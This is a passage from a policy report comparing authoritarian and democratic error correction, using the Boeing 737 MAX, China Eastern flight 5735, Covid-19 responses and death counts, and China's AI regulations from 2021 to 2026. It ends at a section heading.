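The committee found that Boeing had known of the danger since 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to react to a false MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX turned out to need simulator training, which gave it a reason to play down new features. The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. In a 2016 survey of these employees, 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived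 undue pressure.

Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation in 1996, so unlike the regulator that failed at Fukushima, the FAA did not also have to promote the industry it oversaw. But its dependence on Boeing's staff had a similar effect.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act after relatives of the crash victims lobbied for it. The act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without the pilot's input. It also gives the FAA a say in which company employees may act on its behalf, bans managers from pressuring those employees, and protects whistleblowers at manufacturers.

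The criminal case accomplished less. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and it agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, in return for a deferred prosecution. A jury acquitted the only employee to stand trial. In 2024 the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. The company offered to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal. The department then dropped the charge in exchange for about $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and spending on safety. The same judge dismissed the case in November 2025, writing that he did not think dismissal served the public but that he lacked the power to refuse it.

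### The door plug

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused door blew out of a nearly new Alaska Airlines MAX 9 flying out of Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts that held the panel and never put them back. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day and capped Boeing's production. In 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, blamed both Boeing's training and supervision and the FAA's weak oversight of the factory.

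The 2020 law was mainly about how the FAA approves designs, and the door plug accident came from a manufacturing error, so the accident doesn't prove that the law failed. An expert panel set up by the law provided more direct evidence in February 2024, when it reported that some Boeing employees who acted for the FAA still feared retaliation for raising safety concerns.

Congress had also weakened its own requirement that airliners certified after December 2022 have modern cockpit alerting systems. Two MAX models were going to miss the deadline, and Congress exempted them that month in return for other safety changes. The American system had exposed the causes of the MAX crashes in great detail but only partly fixed them. The FAA did at least ground the aircraft faster the second time.

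### Flight 5735

On 21 March 2022, China Eastern flight 5735 from Kunming to Guangzhou dived from 29,000 feet into a hillside in Guangxi. The state-owned airline grounded its other 737-800s, an older model than the MAX without MCAS. Searchers found the voice recorder within two days, and investigators began examining it the next day, according to Reuters' *China examines cockpit voice recorder from crashed airliner*. Officials promised openness, but censors deleted articles and posts containing detailed questions.

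Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, requires the state where an aircraft crashes to investigate, solely to prevent further accidents and not to assign blame. The state must produce a preliminary report within 30 days and publish a final one as soon as possible, within twelve months if it can. If the final report takes longer, the state must publish a statement on each anniversary of the crash describing its progress and any safety issues.

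States have had a binding duty to publish a final report since 1994 and to make anniversary statements since 2010, according to *The Timely Release of Annex 13 Final Reports* (2024), a paper by the International Society of Air Safety Investigators. The rules apply even if investigators suspect a deliberate act, though investigators can leave out sensitive security information. Annex 13 also calls for an investigating body independent of the regulator. In the United States the NTSB is separate from the FAA, but in China the accident investigators are a division of the CAAC, which also supervises the airlines.

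The CAAC issued a summary of its preliminary findings on 20 April 2022 but, as The Vibes reported, said it would not release the preliminary report itself. It had found nothing abnormal in the aircraft, the crew or the weather. In March 2023 it called the accident very complicated and extremely rare, and in March 2024 it repeated that the staff had been qualified and the weather safe. It has published nothing further on the accident. In 2025 a Chinese citizen requested the progress report under China's disclosure rules. According to a document that circulated on Chinese social media, which journalists could not authenticate, the CAAC refused because disclosure might endanger "national security and social stability".

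### What the American records contain

The NTSB had taken part in the investigation because the aircraft was American-made, and had repaired the damaged recorders in its laboratory. Annex 13 forbids a participating state to release such material without the consent of the state leading the investigation, but the United States has formally registered an exception. Under the U.S. Code, the NTSB must release its records on a foreign accident when the final report appears or after two years, whichever comes first.

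In March 2024, a day before the two years were up, the NTSB's lead investigator, Sathya Silva, emailed her Chinese counterpart to warn him or her about this law and say she would prefer the CAAC to publish the flight data in its own report. *MU5735 Files Released Under FOIA*, an unofficial mirror of the released emails, includes the exchange, with most of the Chinese reply blacked out. The NTSB took the law to mean that it had to answer requests, so the data stayed private until it replied on 29 April 2026 to a request that a Chinese citizen had filed in January under the Freedom of Information Act.

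The records showed that the fuel switches of both engines had moved from "run" to "cutoff" at cruising altitude. A pilot has to pull each switch up before it will move. The control columns then went forward and the aircraft rolled through a full circle. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Data suggest struggle in cockpit before deadly China Eastern plane crash* (2026), the former NTSB investigator Jeff Guzzetti called the dive intentional. He thought the back-and-forth movement of the control wheels suggested two people fighting over them. John Cox, a retired airline pilot, agreed that the commands came from the cockpit but did not consider the evidence of a struggle conclusive.

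An analyst quoted in *Flight data bolsters claim China Eastern plane was deliberately crashed in 2022* (Regan, 2026) noted that nobody had moved the switches back to restart the engines. This is limited evidence, because the data recorder lost power about 23 seconds after the switches moved. The aircraft later levelled off and climbed briefly before its final dive, and no released record shows who was flying it then.

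The voice recorder had a battery and probably kept running. According to Fear of Landing's *Fuel Switches in the Cutoff Position on China Eastern flight 5735*, American engineers had recovered all four of its audio channels in excellent quality by July 2022 and had given everything to the CAAC without keeping a copy. The CAAC has had the best evidence of what happened for more than four years.

The first official information about the cause of this crash came from abroad, as did the first news of the Chernobyl accident. Posts about the files soon disappeared from Chinese platforms. If the aircraft had contained no American parts, the United States would probably have had no file for anyone to request.

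In China's defence, the NTSB said its work had found no safety issues, so China probably isn't hiding a dangerous fault in the 737-800. Many other governments are also late with their reports. ISASI's paper found public reports for only 74 per cent of fatal accidents to larger aircraft between 1990 and 2021. It suggests that some states wrongly believe a suspected crime releases them from the duty to report. But the CAAC has not given that reason, and it has stopped issuing even the annual statements, which need not name a cause.

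France handled a similar crash differently. After a Germanwings co-pilot flew an Airbus into the Alps in March 2015, a prosecutor told the public within two days that the act was deliberate. Investigators published their final report within a year, with recommendations on pilots' mental health.

### The four intervals

The intervals for the MAX run from the first crash, and those for flight 5735 from the day it went down.

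| Event | Insiders knew | Public told | Government acted | Rule revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | Boeing: 6 years before | Of MCAS: about 2 weeks. Of the FAA's estimate: 13 months | FAA advice to pilots: 9 days. Grounding: 133 days in China, 135 in the United States | 26 months (certification law) |
| Flight 5735 | Within about 2 months | Of the crash: same day. Of the likely cause: 8 weeks through leaks, 4 years through American records, never by China | Same day (state airline's grounding) | No public revision |

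Every government, including China's, let the MAX fly for more than four months after the first crash, though most of the attention has gone to the two days between the Chinese and American groundings. Boeing's engineers had the information that would have justified grounding it earlier, much as the designers of the Three Mile Island reactor had the warning about its valve.

### How Chinese flying became safe

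The secrecy over flight 5735 is odd because China had gone from one of the worst air safety records in the world in the early 1990s to one of the best. A China Southern 737 crashed near Guilin in 1992, killing 141 people, and in 1994 a Soviet-built airliner broke up near Xi'an, killing 160, after mechanics plugged two autopilot cables into the wrong sockets. Flight 5735 was the first fatal crash of a mainline Chinese carrier in nearly twelve years.

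Much of the improvement came through cooperation between specialists. The CAAC modelled its regulations on the FAA's and worked with American and European experts, while Boeing and Airbus trained Chinese pilots, mechanics and managers. Airlines replaced their Soviet aircraft and began routinely checking flight data for risky manoeuvres that had not led to an accident. In 2004 the Civil Aviation University of China set up a confidential reporting system similar to the one NASA has run in the United States since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics report mistakes and near misses to a body that cannot punish them, and it removes their names before passing on the lessons.

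A system like this addresses the weakness Drexel and Kelley see in China, where people can lose their careers for reporting bad news. It doesn't need newspapers or elections, and it doesn't embarrass officials. Nobody has isolated its effect, though, because newer aircraft, better training and stricter supervision came in over the same years. China also had unusual incentives to learn, since its airlines wanted to fly abroad and foreign manufacturers wanted to sell them aircraft. Crashes were too visible for officials to pretend that the old methods worked.

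The protection for people who admit mistakes has limits. After a regional jet crashed at Yichun in 2010, killing 44, the government published a report within two years, but a court later sent the surviving captain to prison. Cox told the Associated Press, in a story carried by the San Mateo Daily Journal, that pilots everywhere hesitate to report mental illness because they may lose their medical certificate and their income. If a pilot did crash flight 5735 on purpose, the warning signs were the kind a confidential system is least likely to catch.

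Chinese airlines and regulators may have learned privately from the crash. Fortune (2022) cited a Chinese news report that China Eastern had tightened its cockpit rules. The CAAC may also have drawn conclusions from the voice recording and shared them with Chinese airlines, but foreign airlines have not heard the recording and cannot learn from it, and the relatives of the 132 dead cannot check whether anything has changed.

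## Covid-19 in China and in democracies

The CAAC's silence about flight 5735 has deprived foreign airlines of some safety lessons. Wuhan officials' silence about a new virus in January 2020 did far more harm, because infections were doubling every few days. Yet China then contained the virus more completely than almost any other country, which is the best modern evidence for authoritarian decisiveness. In 2022 it kept its containment policy long after it had begun to fail, then dropped it within weeks.

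### Three weeks in Wuhan

The first known patients fell ill in the first half of December 2019. On 27 December Zhang Jixian, a lung specialist, reported a cluster of strange pneumonia cases to local disease control officials. Three days later Ai Fen, who ran the emergency department at Wuhan Central Hospital, received a laboratory report that identified a patient's infection as SARS, the disease China had covered up in 2002, though the virus was actually a close relative of the one that causes SARS. She sent a photograph of the report to a colleague, and it soon reached Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at her hospital, who warned his former classmates in a private chat group.

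Screenshots of Li's message spread online. On 1 January the Wuhan police announced that they had dealt with eight people for spreading rumours, and two days later they made Li sign a reprimand. Ai's hospital rebuked her too. Li went back to work, caught the virus from a patient and died on 7 February. His death caused so much public anger that Beijing sent investigators, and in March the police withdrew the reprimand and apologised to his family.

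After SARS, China built an online system that let hospitals report dangerous infections straight to Beijing. In Wuhan, local health officials told hospitals to clear cases with them first. They also required proof of a link to one seafood market, which excluded patients who had caught the virus from other people. For nearly two weeks, until 17 January, officials registered no new cases, while the city and the province held their annual political meetings. The system failed because of the weakness Drexel and Kelley describe, not for lack of money or computers. Local officials still had more to lose from reporting bad news than from hiding it.

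The national government also withheld information. On 3 January the National Health Commission ordered laboratories not to publish anything about the virus. Zhang Yongzhen's laboratory in Shanghai had sequenced its genome by 5 January, and an Australian colleague put the sequence online six days later. The authorities closed the laboratory the next day for "rectification". On 14 January the head of the commission told provincial officials in a closed teleconference that the outbreak was the most serious challenge since SARS, according to documents that the Associated Press later obtained. The public learned on 20 January that the virus was passing between people. During those six days a Wuhan neighbourhood held a banquet for some 40,000 families, and large numbers of people left the city for the lunar new year.

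Shengjie Lai and colleagues estimated in Nature in 2020 how many cases China could have prevented by acting sooner. They used phone location data to simulate how travellers carried the virus between Chinese cities, then moved the start of the control measures to earlier dates. If China had acted one week earlier, it would have had 66 per cent fewer cases by the end of February. The reduction would have been 86 per cent with two weeks and 95 per cent with three. In another early model, reviewed in *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters*, the possible reduction in infections was as high as 98.9 per cent.

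The larger figures are an unfair measure of concealment, because on 2 January, three weeks before the lockdown, doctors knew of only a few dozen patients and nobody had published the virus's genetic sequence. No government would have closed a city of 11 million on that evidence. The one-week figure is a reasonable estimate, because the commission's head had given his warning by 16 January. But earlier action in China might not have prevented a pandemic, since an infected traveller had reached Thailand by 13 January.

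Other governments had to rely on information that leaked out of China. Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee later reviewed the classified reports that American officials received in December 2019 and January 2020, and found that the most useful early warnings came from public reporting, diplomatic cables and medical experts rather than spies (Merchant, 2023, *Congress to the intel community*). Taiwan made the best use of a leak. On 31 December Luo Yi-jun, a health official in Taipei, read copies of the Wuhan doctors' messages on a Taiwanese forum, and inspectors began boarding flights from Wuhan that day.

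In 2025 a group of experts advising the World Health Organization said that China was still withholding hundreds of early genetic sequences and information they wanted about Wuhan's markets and laboratories. They therefore could not rule out a laboratory accident, though they thought most of the evidence favoured a natural origin.

### The lockdown and two quiet years

On 23 January the government stopped public transport in Wuhan and travel out of the city, and other cities in the province followed within days (Bushman, Worby and colleagues, 2021, *Transmission of SARS-CoV-2 before and after symptom onset*). *Policy disparities in response to the first wave of COVID-19* reports that by 6 March China had fewer than 100 new reported cases a day. In Germany that month, daily cases rose from fewer than 100 to 4,000 in two weeks. The Wuhan lockdown lasted 76 days, after which officials used phone-based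 health passes, tested whole cities repeatedly and traced contacts by satellite positioning.

*China's Fight Against COVID-19* cites an estimate by Lai's group that without these measures China would have had 67 times as many cases by the end of February. It also describes a model in which waiting five more days would have tripled the size of the epidemic. So the models that show the delay did harm also show that the lockdown prevented many cases.

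By the end of 2020 China had reported 4,791 deaths, about three per million people. This figure is too low. Wuhan raised its count by half in April 2020, and independent estimates suggest the true early toll was up to three times the official one. Even ten times as many deaths would be about 32 per million, compared with the 297 reported by the average country. A 2021 BMJ study of China's death registers found that deaths in Wuhan were 56 per cent above the expected level in the first three months of 2020, while deaths in the rest of the country were slightly below it. The state keeps these registers, but no foreign evidence from 2020 or 2021 suggests a large hidden epidemic.

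Strict rules alone don't explain China's success against Covid-19. In *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 transmission*, a review of evidence from four countries, only Argentina, Chile, Peru and Oman had a higher median score than China on an index of how strict governments' measures were over 2020. Peru had one of the worst death rates in the world. Many Peruvians had to go out each day to earn money or buy food, and the state could not feed them at home or test them in large numbers. China had the officials, neighbourhood committees and technology to enforce its rules, so its success owed at least as much to state capacity as to the lack of elections.

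### Zero-Covid in 2022

*COVID-19 Vaccination Strategy in China* describes such measures as partly a way to buy time for vaccines and medicines. China had vaccines by the end of 2020 but used the time badly. Regulators at first approved them mainly for people under 60, because the trials had included few older volunteers. Later, many families and doctors thought the very old were too frail to be vaccinated, and with almost no virus around, they saw little reason to take the risk. In March 2022 only about half of Chinese people over 80 had received two doses. By November two-thirds had, but only 40 per cent had received a booster.

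The Omicron variant reached mainland China in December 2021, caused its first local outbreak in January 2022 and spread too easily for the old methods to contain. Shanghai confined its 25 million residents for about two months that spring, and many ran short of food. Hong Kong, where most people over 80 were unvaccinated, briefly had one of the highest death rates in the world. In May a team at Fudan University in Shanghai estimated in Nature Medicine that letting Omicron spread unchecked would kill about 1.55 million people in China within six months. The team also found that vaccinating the old and supplying antiviral drugs could prevent most of these deaths.

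So the government knew of the problem, and researchers were able to publish it, but the government treated the forecast more as a reason to continue zero-Covid than as a reason to prepare for its end. When the head of the World Health Organization said the same month that the policy was not sustainable, Chinese censors removed his remarks from social media. In July Beijing's city government announced that people would need a vaccination to enter many public places. It dropped the plan within about two days after complaints online, although the state had been willing to confine people to their homes.

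As with the one-child policy, China did not change course early, even though it had few veto players. Xi Jinping had made zero-Covid his own policy and defended it at the party congress in October, so no official had an interest in telling him that it was failing.

The government eased some rules on 11 November. On 24 November a fire in an apartment block in Urumqi, in the far west, killed ten people, and many Chinese believed that lockdown barriers had trapped the victims. Crowds in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against censorship, and some called for Xi to step down. On 7 December the government dropped most of the remaining controls.

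The protests probably sped up the end of the policy, which came within two weeks, but they are not a clear case of error correction without elections. The easing had begun before the fire, cases were already at a record high, and local governments were running out of money for testing. The police also tracked down protesters and detained some of them for months. The way the policy ended shows why speed isn't always a virtue. The government had started a new campaign to vaccinate the old only eight days earlier, it was winter, and pharmacies soon ran out of fever medicine.

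### Counting the winter's dead

In December 2022 Chinese officials said they would count a death as Covid only if the virus had caused pneumonia or respiratory failure. In the first month after the zero-Covid policy ended, they reported a few dozen deaths. On 14 January 2023 they announced almost 60,000 deaths in hospitals, and by 9 February the total was 83,150. Neither figure included people who had died at home.

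Hong Xiao and colleagues published an independent estimate in JAMA Network Open that August. They used obituaries of current and retired staff at three Chinese universities to measure the rise in death rates, then extended the result to the rest of the country with data on how often people in each province searched online for funeral parlours and similar terms. They estimated 1.87 million excess deaths among people over 30 in December and January, about 22 times the official figure. The range was wide, from 0.71 to 4.43 million, and university staff are not typical of the population.

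A simpler check, based on cremations in Zhejiang province, gives a similar answer. The province published figures showing about 171,000 cremations in the first quarter of 2023, some 72,000 more than a year earlier, and then removed them from its website. China has about 21.5 times as many people as Zhejiang, so the same increase everywhere would mean roughly 1.5 million extra deaths, not counting those in December 2022. China's annual statistics are consistent with a smaller toll, recording about 690,000 more deaths in 2023 than in 2022, but even that is eight times the number that officials had attributed to Covid.

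### Taiwan, South Korea and New Zealand

Three democracies kept deaths nearly as low as China did in 2020, two of them without a national lockdown. After suffering badly from SARS, Taiwan set up a command centre for epidemics. It screened travellers, rationed masks and quarantined people with contacts abroad, and went more than eight months of 2020 without a local case.

South Korea had learned from a more recent mistake. When MERS, another coronavirus, arrived in May 2015, the government refused for 18 days to name the hospitals where people were catching it. Patients kept visiting them, and 38 people died in the outbreak. The press, the opposition and the mayor of Seoul attacked the secrecy, and within about two months parliament had changed the law to require disclosure. The country also created a fast procedure for approving tests. In 2020 it approved the first commercial Covid test about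 two weeks after its first case, and it published so much detail about patients' movements that some people complained about their privacy. This is perhaps the clearest example of error correction in this report. After SARS, China improved its equipment but kept the penalties for speaking out.

New Zealand shows that a democracy can impose a lockdown as strict as China's. It locked down on 25 March 2020, with about 200 cases and no deaths, and had eliminated the virus by June. In August a court ruled that the stay-at-home order was justified but had lacked a proper legal basis for its first nine days. Two months later, voters re-elected the government by a landslide. Unlike China, New Zealand gave up its zero-Covid policy gradually, starting in October 2021, and opened its borders once more than 90% of people over 12 had received two vaccine doses.

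All three had advantages. Taiwan and New Zealand are islands, though so is Britain, and South Korea can be reached only by sea and air. The disease also came to them from abroad, after a warning, whereas China had to discover it.

### Britain, the United States and the inquiries

People in Britain could read about Wuhan by the end of January 2020 and about Italy's overwhelmed hospitals by early March. The government ordered a lockdown on 23 March, about seven weeks after the first British cases. A public inquiry under Heather Hallett, a former judge, found in July 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, influenza. In its second report, in November 2025, the inquiry called the response "too little, too late". According to the modelling it relied on, a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave, nearly half the total. The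 inquiry also concluded that faster and milder measures might have made a lockdown unnecessary.

A week's delay did comparable damage in Wuhan and London, but the delays had different causes. Chinese officials had suppressed the facts, while British ministers knew them and doubted that people would tolerate restrictions for long. Britain's Covid-19 inquiry obtained ministers' private messages and questioned two former prime ministers in public. But it published its main findings on the decisions of 2020 more than five years later, after the party responsible had lost power, largely for other reasons.

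In the United States, President Donald Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward on 7 February 2020 that the virus was deadlier than flu, but he withheld that warning from the public and said in March that he liked to play the virus down. Americans heard the recordings in September, two months before they voted him out, though they returned him to office in 2024. The 2020 election did little to correct the response. More Americans died of Covid in 2021, with vaccines available and a new president, than in 2020. Congress never created an independent commission like the one on the September 2001 attacks. Instead, a House committee with a Democratic majority and then one with a Republican majority published reports that blamed different people.

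Officials in democracies also manipulated numbers. New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo, left residents who died in hospital out of the state's count of nursing home deaths. In January 2021 the state's attorney general, a fellow Democrat, reported that this might have hidden up to half of the deaths, and the health department added thousands to its figures within hours.

The intervals below start with the first known patients in each country, except those for zero-Covid, which start with the first local outbreak of Omicron.

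| Case | Insiders knew | Public told | Government acted | Policy revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan, December 2019 | About 3 weeks | Of a pneumonia cluster: 3 weeks. Of spread between people: 6 weeks | 6 weeks (lockdown) | Over 5 years (new disease law) |
| Zero-Covid, January 2022 | Within 4 months | Of the forecast: same time. Of the deaths that followed the exit: 5 weeks, and only in part | 10 months (first easing) | 11 months |
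| Britain, January 2020 | Before the first case | Before the first case | 7 weeks (lockdown) | 5 years (plans, after the inquiry) |
| United States, January 2020 | Before the first case | Before the first case, but the president played it down | 8 weeks (national guidelines) | No agreed revision |
| South Korea (MERS), May 2015 | Same day | Of the outbreak: same day. Of the hospitals: 18 days | Same day (quarantine, too narrow) | About 2 months |

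Once China's leaders decided to act, they went from public warning to lockdown in three days. Measured from the first patients, though, China was about as slow as Britain. The new Chinese law, in effect since September 2025, rewards people who report an outbreak promptly and protects them if the report turns out to be a false alarm. It covers only reports to the authorities, so a doctor who did what Li did would still be taking a risk.

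### Speed against openness

The political scientist Stasavage argues in *Democracy, Autocracy, and Emergency Threats* (2020) that these events fit a very old pattern. In 1012, the Chinese emperor Zhenzong responded to a drought by sending the affected areas 30,000 bushels of a fast-growing rice and officials to teach farmers how to plant it. In 862, another emperor had kept taking food from starving provinces to feed his army. When famine struck England in 1315, Edward II could not ignore it because he had to deal with Parliament, but he lacked the officials to make merchants obey him.

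Stasavage sees a trade-off here. Autocracies with strong states can act fast, but they can also ignore an emergency or suppress news of it. Democracies find it hard to hide a threat, but they may respond slowly because they divide power among many people. He thinks an outbreak in a large American city could not have stayed secret as Wuhan's did.

Taiwan and South Korea were both open and fast, so a country does not have to choose between openness and speed. Stasavage attributes their responses to earlier investment in preventive capacity, which he prefers to giving leaders emergency powers or leaving everything to local governments. He is unsure whether voters will pay for it. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded presidents for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation. Voters overlook prevention much as Sen found they overlook chronic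 hunger, because an epidemic that does not happen makes no news. But South Korean and Taiwanese voters remembered a recent epidemic.

### Were autocracies faster?

Researchers soon tested the first half of the trade-off on many countries. Cheibub, Hong and Przeworski (2020), in *Rights and Deaths*, looked at how far the epidemic had spread when governments closed schools, banned public meetings, shut workplaces and imposed lockdowns. Democracies acted later, and the most solid ones were particularly slow. When enough people were dying, many democracies took the same measures as autocracies. Democracies also differed greatly from one another, in ways the researchers could not explain. *Democrats, Authoritarians, and the Coronavirus* similarly concludes that authoritarian governments reached their strictest measures sooner, although those measures were no stricter in the end.

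The difference shrank with more data. Schmotz and Tansey (2023), in *Regime type and decisive responses to Covid-19*, followed 186 countries until June 2021 and recorded when each introduced eight kinds of restriction and three kinds of economic support. They estimated how likely each type of government was to take a given step on a given day, adjusting for income, the quality of the administration and the number of infections. Across 3,696 versions of the model, they found almost no evidence that more authoritarian governments acted faster or more severely. Simple comparisons showed differences, but these disappeared after adjusting for the other factors.

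This is a serious problem for the decisiveness claim, but the main models count time from 30 January 2020, when the World Health Organization declared an emergency, a week after Wuhan's lockdown. They therefore compare how countries reacted to a warning they had all received, and they do not measure how well governments enforced their rules.

### Did democracies have more deaths?

Democracies had much higher reported death rates from Covid-19 than authoritarian states. Narita and Sudo (2021), in *The Curse of Democracy*, compared 164 countries in 2020 using a democracy index from the Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project. A simple correlation could mislead, because democracies are richer and have older populations. Narita and Sudo therefore relied on differences in democracy that came from five historical factors, such as the death rate among early European settlers, and that Covid could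 not have caused. In their median estimate, an increase of one standard deviation in democracy, roughly the difference between Mexico and Denmark, led to 350 more deaths per million.

This estimate is implausibly large. China and the United States are three standard deviations apart, so democracy alone would account for 1,050 deaths per million (3 × 350), about the whole American toll for 2020. The method also requires that the historical factors affect reported deaths only through democracy. Settler mortality was highest in tropical Africa, where many states today register few deaths of any kind, so those countries would report few Covid deaths whether or not they were democracies. Narita and Sudo warn that false reporting may affect the result. When they used excess deaths, their estimates were too imprecise to support any conclusion.

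*Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data?* (Knutsen and Kolvani, 2022) focuses on excess deaths in comparing democracies and autocracies. It uses data for up to 175 countries until September 2021, including The Economist's estimates of excess deaths. The more democratic countries reported about 1,160 deaths per million on average, and the more autocratic ones about 390. But the autocracies missed about 1,520 deaths per million, and the democracies about 510. With the missing deaths added, the totals are similar, at roughly 1,900 per million in the autocracies and 1,700 in the democracies. After allowing for income, age and other factors, Knutsen and Kolvani found no clear link between democracy and excess deaths.

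Knutsen and Kolvani did find a link between democracy and excess deaths when they took account of state capacity, which they measured by how impartially officials apply the rules. Democracies had fewer excess deaths than autocracies where administration was at least about as good as in Mexico or Poland, but may have had more where it was very weak. *Political and Social Correlates of Covid-19 Mortality* had also concluded, from reported deaths early in the pandemic, that state capacity mattered more than accountability. McMann and Tisch, in a V-Dem paper, attribute democracies' better record on preventing deaths to lower corruption. Other researchers whom Knutsen and Kolvani cite found that jailing journalists or enforcing quarantines with violence did not lower death rates.

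The weak point of Knutsen and Kolvani's study is its excess deaths data. Many states publish no usable figures, so The Economist's model estimated them from 121 indicators, a few of which measure democracy. The estimate for a closed state therefore depends partly on how closed the state is. Knutsen and Kolvani warn of this, and their main results held up fairly well with other data.

### Signs of invented numbers

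Some governments falsified their Covid figures, much as Chinese officials had falsified harvest reports in 1958. Hacked passport records from Belarus implied that excess deaths were about 14 times the country's reported Covid deaths. Turkmenistan reported no cases at all for almost two years. A former employee of Russia's statistics agency described a regional official who drew a line by hand to flatten the curve.

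But a gap between reported and excess deaths doesn't prove that a government lied, because poor countries lack tests and doctors. Peru's official toll rose from 69,342 to 180,764 when it widened its definition of a Covid death, though nobody had been hiding the extra deaths. Researchers therefore also look for signs that the daily numbers were altered. Genuine counts vary from day to day, so a series that is too smooth is suspicious. Invented figures also often break Benford's law, under which about 30 per cent of the numbers in many natural data sets begin with 1 and fewer than 5 per cent with 9.

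Across roughly 200 states, less democratic countries have larger undercounts, smoother daily figures and greater departures from Benford's law, even after controlling for their health systems and ability to collect data. However, the strength of the health system explains nearly three times as much of the variation in undercounting as democracy does.

### The choice of end date

Many early comparisons used data that ended soon after the epidemic began. One study of deaths in 106 countries, described in Transforming Society, used data on government responses only up to 9 April 2020. Even Knutsen and Kolvani's data end more than a year before China's exit from zero-Covid. The table gives rounded figures for reported deaths, with the later ones based mainly on data that Johns Hopkins University collected until March 2023.

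| Place | Reported deaths per million by end of 2020 | By March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 3 | About 60 (about 1,300 on Xiao's estimate) |
| Taiwan | Fewer than 1 | 740 |
| New Zealand | 5 | 500 |
| South Korea | 18 | 660 |
| Britain | 1,100 | 3,300 |
| United States | 1,050 | 3,400 |

In 2020 China's Covid-19 death rate was hundreds of times lower than America's. By 2023, if Xiao's central estimate is right, it was about two and a half times lower than America's and about twice as high as Taiwan's or South Korea's. The comparison with Taiwan and South Korea is a little unfair to China, because excess deaths in those two countries were also higher than reported deaths. Even Xiao's highest estimate, about 3,100 per million, is slightly below the American figure. Two years of containment saved many lives, mostly by delaying infection until the virus had become milder and most people had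 been able to get a vaccine. New Zealand achieved the same delay and lost a far smaller share of its people when it ended.

All of these comparisons count each death in the country where it happened, so any deaths in Italy or Peru that resulted from China's silence in January 2020 count against Italy and Peru rather than China.

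## China's AI rules, 2021 to 2026

The Chinese government began to regulate AI in 2021, before any AI system had caused a disaster, whereas it locked down Wuhan when COVID-19 was already killing people. People who believe that authoritarian states regulate technology faster and more firmly often cite the AI rules. Whether the rules came quickly and whether they are firm are separate questions, and the dangers they address matter as much. For example, a government may punish a company whose chatbot insults the Communist Party but rely on voluntary guidelines to keep the same chatbot from helping someone make a weapon.

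### Six rules in five years

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which runs the country's internet censorship, wrote most of the AI rules together with other ministries. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers, describes regulating one technology or use at a time as a "small-incision" approach.

| Subject of the rule | Draft published | Issued | In force | From draft to force |
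|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 27 August 2021 | 31 December 2021 | 1 March 2022 | 6 months |
| Deep synthesis (deepfakes and similar media) | 28 January 2022 | 25 November 2022 | 10 January 2023 | 11 months |
| Generative AI services | 11 April 2023 | 10 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | 4 months |
| Labels on AI-generated content | 14 September 2024 | 7 March 2025 | 1 September 2025 | Nearly 12 months |
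| Cybersecurity Law amendment | 14 September 2022 (first draft) | 28 October 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Over 3 years |
| Human-like interaction services | 27 December 2025 | 10 April 2026 | 15 July 2026 | Over 6 months |

The generative AI rule shows how fast the system can work. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published its draft less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It adopted the text on 23 May 2023, within two weeks of the end of the public consultation, and six other agencies approved it, according to the order that opens the CAC's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Seven agencies had to agree, but all of them answer to the same leaders, so they were less of an obstacle than seven veto players would be in a divided government.

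Rulemaking is slower when the national legislature has to act. The amendment to the Cybersecurity Law began in 2022 as a bill about penalties and gained its article on AI late in the process. That article directs the state to support AI innovation and strengthen ethics and safety supervision, but sets no detailed duties for companies.

China has no general AI law. The government put one on its legislative plan in 2023, and the National People's Congress listed AI legislation in its plans for 2025 and 2026, but neither has published a draft. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that on 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the government's planning body, promised to speed up work on a "basic and comprehensive" law. ifeng's *美媒：中国正在给狂奔的人工智能装上“安全阀”* (2026) reported that she also promised transition periods for companies, trial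 zones with lighter rules and regular revision of outdated clauses. The European Union, with 27 governments and an elected parliament to satisfy, has had a general AI law since 2024.

China writes narrow rules very fast and broad ones slowly. Its rulemaking also looks slower when timed from when the danger appeared rather than from the first draft. In August 2019, Zao, an app that put users' faces into film scenes, became very popular in China. The government required labels on such videos from January 2020, but its full rules on deepfakes took effect three years later.

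The 2022 rule on recommendation algorithms was partly a response to Chinese press reporting. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described how delivery platforms' software kept shortening food couriers' deadlines, which led couriers to run red lights to avoid fines. The article caused a public outcry, and the rule requires platforms to improve the algorithms that set couriers' orders, pay and working hours. It also bans companies from using a customer's habits to charge unfair prices, as the lawyers 解, 任 and 周 point out in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026). Press reporting helped correct an error here without elections, but the article exposed private companies and did not blame the party.

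China may also learn from mistakes that the press and courts of other countries expose. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued the American company Character.AI, claiming that its chatbot had contributed to her son's suicide. Fourteen months later the CAC published its draft on human-like services, which simulate a personality and build an emotional relationship with the user. The lawsuit may not have prompted the draft, but Chinese regulators could read about it and similar cases without Chinese newspapers having to investigate. The final rule requires providers to tell users they are talking to an AI, guard against emotional dependence and protect minors.

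### Registration and the 90 per cent test

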